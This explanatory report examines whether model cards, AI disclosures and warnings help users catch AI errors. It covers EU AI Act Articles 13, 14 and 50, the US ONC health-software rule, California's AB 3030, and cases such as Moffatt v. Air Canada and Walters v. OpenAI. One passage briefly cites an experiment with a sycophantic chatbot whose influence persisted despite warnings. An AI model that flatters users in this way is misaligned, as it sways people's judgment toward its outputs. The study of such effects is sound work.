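Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday could have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because they uploaded the two batches only a week apart, both within three weeks of the holiday. The untouched models should also have accounted for much of any holiday dip. With so few models, the difference between batches may be due to chance, and Liang and colleagues recommend larger studies.

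Even a clear rise in downloads would be weak evidence about reliance. Downloads reflect which models developers choose, and people can download a model without using it well. An honest limitations section should also lead some readers to reject a model that is wrong for their purpose, which would reduce downloads. Judged by downloads, a card that exaggerated a model's strengths could therefore seem more successful than one that prevented a mistake.

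None of these studies randomly assigned end users to read a card or label and then recorded whether they followed right answers and overrode wrong ones. Mozannar and colleagues' traffic-light experiment came close, but every group read the same card. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested a different kind of AI label, the mark that identifies an image as AI-generated. It compared people who saw correct labels, some incorrect labels or no labels, and measured how accurately each group judged true and false claims. A test of Model Facts could use the same design, with correct and incorrect predictions in place of true and false claims.

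### Do buyers and deployers pass the information on?

Defenders of model cards can reply that end users were never meant to read them. Michael Craige, who runs a company called Precoh, makes this argument about US rules for AI in health records in *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). The rules required suppliers to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool, including how they had tested it and which uses they cautioned against. Craige argues that the disclosures mainly served purchasing officers, compliance staff and quality committees, who needed a standard way to compare and audit products.

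Hospitals valued the information. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked regulators to keep the requirement. Regulators removed it in October 2026, despite objections from hospitals and clinicians that they would now have to vet AI tools themselves. According to Craige, the government had justified its proposal partly on the grounds that clinical usefulness had not been demonstrated. If such documents mainly help institutions, a study of bedside decisions could find no benefit even when a hospital had used them to reject a dangerous product. But the institutional benefit also needs evidence, and Craige's article is an argument rather than a study.

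A hospital can tell its nurses how often a sepsis alarm is right on their ward, which the model's supplier can't. If the model's card gives the share of cases it catches and its false alarm rate, the hospital can combine these with its own sepsis rate of 5% and write, "On this ward, about 3 in 10 alarms are right." If the card gives only an overall accuracy, the hospital can't calculate that figure and has to test the model itself. Leaving results off the card therefore harms even users who would never have read it, because nobody can turn the missing results into guidance for them.

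It is not clear how often organizations take this step. Duke writes guidance for clinicians, but its sheets cover models from its own projects, so its staff already have the data and the people who understand them. A small hospital that buys a finished product has neither. Eighteen of the 20 analysts in Crisan and colleagues' study said, without being asked, that an interactive card would help them share information with colleagues or clients. That is a stated intention, and one analyst who praised the card would still want a simpler version for people outside the company.

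An organization also has to keep its guidance up to date. If the hospital admits more patients with sepsis, or the supplier changes the model, the figure "3 in 10" becomes wrong. Craige proposes that suppliers publish their disclosures in a versioned, machine-readable form so that hospitals can check them continuously. Software could then alert the hospital when a sentence on the nurse's screen no longer matches the model.

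Someone who uses a general chatbot at home has no hospital or employer to do any of this. Unless the developer writes the guidance, the veterinary student asking about a horse's medication has only the notice under the chat box.

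## What must users be told by law, and does a warning shift responsibility?

The most detailed disclosure rules in the European Union and the United States cover information for organizations that use AI systems. End users mostly receive a notice that AI is involved, which doesn't help them decide which answers to override.

| Rule | Who receives the information | What it covers | When it applies |
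|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers, such as a bank | Accuracy, and circumstances that affect it | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People who oversee the system, such as a loan officer | No set text, but they must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of over-reliance | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Anyone who interacts with an AI | That it is an AI | Since August 2, 2026 |
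| US rule on certified health software | Selected users of the software | 31 facts about each predictive tool | Until December 28, 2026 |
| California rule on patient communications | Patients | That AI wrote the message, and how to reach a person | Since January 1, 2025 |

None of these rules specifies a test of whether the information improves users' decisions.

### Instructions for the bank

The EU AI Act sets its strictest information requirements for high-risk systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which puts a system on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. If a bank buys a system that recommends whether to approve loans, the bank is the deployer. Its loan officers are not, because employees who follow their employer's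 instructions don't count as separate deployers, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider must supply instructions for use that state the accuracy the bank can expect and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. When appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for specific groups of people.

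The first item is an accuracy statement. The second is close to a behavior description, but Article 13 doesn't explicitly require an error rate for each circumstance. A loan officer who reads "Accuracy may be lower for self-employed applicants" can recognize those applicants, but can't tell whether the system is wrong about one in eight of them or one in two, and so can't tell whether overriding it would help.

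Article 13 requires the instructions to be both "concise" and "complete", which is difficult for a system with many weaknesses. They must also be comprehensible to deployers, so a text that the bank's compliance department understands could satisfy the article even if no loan officer ever sees it, as with a model card that stays with the buyer.

### Awareness for the loan officer

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limitations, interpret its output and override it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" that they may over-rely on the output, a tendency known as automation bias. The provider could do this through training, an on-screen message or the design of the software.

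A message such as "People tend to accept these recommendations too readily" describes the user rather than the AI. Like a generic disclaimer, it applies equally to every loan, so it could lower accuracy by making officers override good recommendations. It could still help officers who respond by looking for errors they can recognize.

People may also become aware of a problem without changing their behavior. In the experiment with a sycophantic chatbot, warnings changed people's view of the chatbot but not its influence on them. If a provider surveyed officers and found that they all knew about automation bias, it would not have shown that they overrode more bad recommendations.

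*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily address requirements like this one. One difficulty is that Article 14 sets no acceptable rate of over-reliance. An experiment would also have to be large. Suppose a provider wants to show that a new screen raises the share of bad recommendations that officers override from 50% to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the provider would need nearly 400 bad recommendations in each group. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, that means nearly 4,000 ordinary decisions per group. Adding errors would shorten the experiment, but it might make officers more careful than in normal work.

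Article 14 requires more than awareness when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose two people check each match and their errors are independent. If each accepts 40% of wrong matches, both will accept only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). However, if each rejects 10% of correct matches, 19% will be rejected by at least one of them. EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

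Providers do not have to comply with either article yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives compliance dates of December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit assessment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original date for credit systems was August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, postponed it.

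### Disclosing that AI is involved

Article 50 took effect on August 2, 2026 and applies to chatbots that are not high-risk. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The notice must appear from the start of the first interaction. Article 50 also covers marking AI-generated content and labeling deepfakes. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

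The European Commission expects the notice to help people "calibrate their trust" in what they read. It could help a customer who thinks a human is answering. But almost everyone in the labeling experiment described earlier already knew they were talking to a chatbot, and "You are talking to an AI" contains no information about how often the AI is wrong. A provider can therefore meet this requirement without telling users that its chatbot makes mistakes.

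### The US rule on health software

The federal rule for health-record software was the closest the United States had come to requiring model cards, according to The Regulatory Review. Developers had to comply from December 31, 2024, as JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework* reports. The rule applied only to developers who sought certification from ONC. Certification is voluntary, but many hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments.

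The US health department (HHS, 2023) presented the rule as a way to give clinical users baseline information. But according to Healthcare Dive, developers only had to make that information available to "a limited set of identified users". A nurse could therefore work with a sepsis alarm without having seen it.

Developers also had to manage risks to qualities such as validity, fairness and intelligibility. Of these, intelligibility concerns the reader most directly, but a nurse who understands a fact sheet can still act on a false alarm.

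In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. After more than 6,400 public comments, it published a final rule on October 28, 2026 that removed only 14. According to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule still ends the duties to support the 31 facts about predictive tools, provide access to those facts and manage the tools' risks. It takes effect on December 28, 2026.

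ONC's stated reasons changed between the proposal and the final rule. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. In the final rule, ONC relied on reports of low engagement among clinical users from developers, who also bore the cost of complying. Low engagement would explain why the information had little effect on decisions, but it doesn't show that the information would be useless if it appeared on the screen beside an alarm.

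Developers can keep the information in their products voluntarily, and hospitals can demand it in contracts, though large hospitals are better placed to negotiate this than small ones. According to the National Law Review, developers may still have duties under medical-device and nondiscrimination law.

### California's rule for patients

California's Assembly Bill 3030 applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for contacting a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

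The disclaimer concerns the message's origin, not its accuracy. The contact instructions may be more useful, because a patient who doubts the advice learns where to check it. Whether patients call will depend partly on how long they have to wait for an answer.

A message needs no disclaimer if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed it. The exemption makes sense if the reviewer catches the AI's errors, but a busy doctor may approve a fluent draft after a glance, and the patient would then receive any errors without the disclaimer. Article 50 has a similar exemption for AI-generated news and other public-interest text that a person has reviewed. The European Commission specifies that superficial checks, such as correcting spelling, don't qualify.

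None of the five rules in the table requires a general chatbot to display a warning that its answers may be wrong. A company may still want to display one in the hope of avoiding liability.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada did not grant the reduction after travel. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, and the airline refused to pay.

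Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In its 2024 decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

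Blanchard and colleagues cite the case as a sign that disclosure gives organizations only limited protection. It is weak evidence for that, because the decision did not depend on a warning that the chatbot could be wrong. Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which requires the customer to have reasonably relied on the misleading statement. A prominent warning might have helped the airline argue that Moffatt's reliance was unreasonable. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

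### When a disclaimer is itself at issue

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia did consider ChatGPT's warnings. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost, partly because the court found that, given the warnings, a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact.

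This ruling doesn't establish that a general disclaimer under the chat box is enough. The journalist had also received a much more specific warning during the conversation, that ChatGPT couldn't open the link to the lawsuit. He soon learned that the accusation was false and never published it. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to damages, so OpenAI might have won without any disclaimer.

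The two cases also involved different questions. Moffatt lost money by following the chatbot's advice, while Walters was the subject of a false statement whose only known reader did not believe it. A customer who overlooks a disclaimer and acts on a wrong answer is closer to Moffatt's position.

Courts expect more from lawyers. Blanchard and colleagues describe cases in the United States and Canada in which judges penalized lawyers for citing rulings that an AI had invented. In one custody dispute, a British Columbia court ordered the lawyer to pay costs and audit all her files. The judges held that the lawyers had failed in their professional duty to verify citations, and did not excuse the mistakes as a tool's errors. Moffatt could have checked the airline's policy by opening a link, which is probably easier than looking up a court ruling, so the different outcomes seem to reflect the lawyers'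 professional duties rather than the effort of checking.

A public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026, so warnings and professional penalties have not prevented the problem. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of filings lawyers prepared with AI.

Marketing can also undermine a disclaimer. US regulators made DoNotPay pay $193,000 for advertising, without evidence, that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. A customer who reads both "as good as a lawyer" and "can make mistakes" has little reason to think the warning applies to their own question.

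### Limiting liability or changing behavior

Suppose that 100 customers act on a chatbot's wrong advice about fares and each loses $650, for a total of $65,000. Without a warning, a court would make the airline compensate them. If the airline had posted a notice that changed nobody's behavior but led the court to find that relying on the chatbot was unreasonable, the customers would bear the same $65,000 loss themselves. If a different notice had led 40 of them to check the policy and avoid the mistake, the total loss would have been $39,000, whoever paid.

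A company that wants to limit its liability has reason to make its warning as broad as possible. The invented chatbot that did poorly on long price lists made 36 errors in 1,000 answers. A specific warning about those lists covers only 12 of the errors, while "This chatbot can make mistakes" covers all 36. A specific warning could also be evidence that the company knew about the weakness and did not fix it. But for users who need three minutes to check an answer, the specific warning is more useful because it directs them to the answers worth checking.

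A company could publish both a general notice and a specific warning. The notice might protect it against errors it didn't foresee, and the warning could reduce how many customers are harmed. To find out whether the warning works, the company would have to measure how often customers accept wrong answers with and without it. A judge doesn't need that measurement to decide whether a reasonable customer should have heeded a notice.
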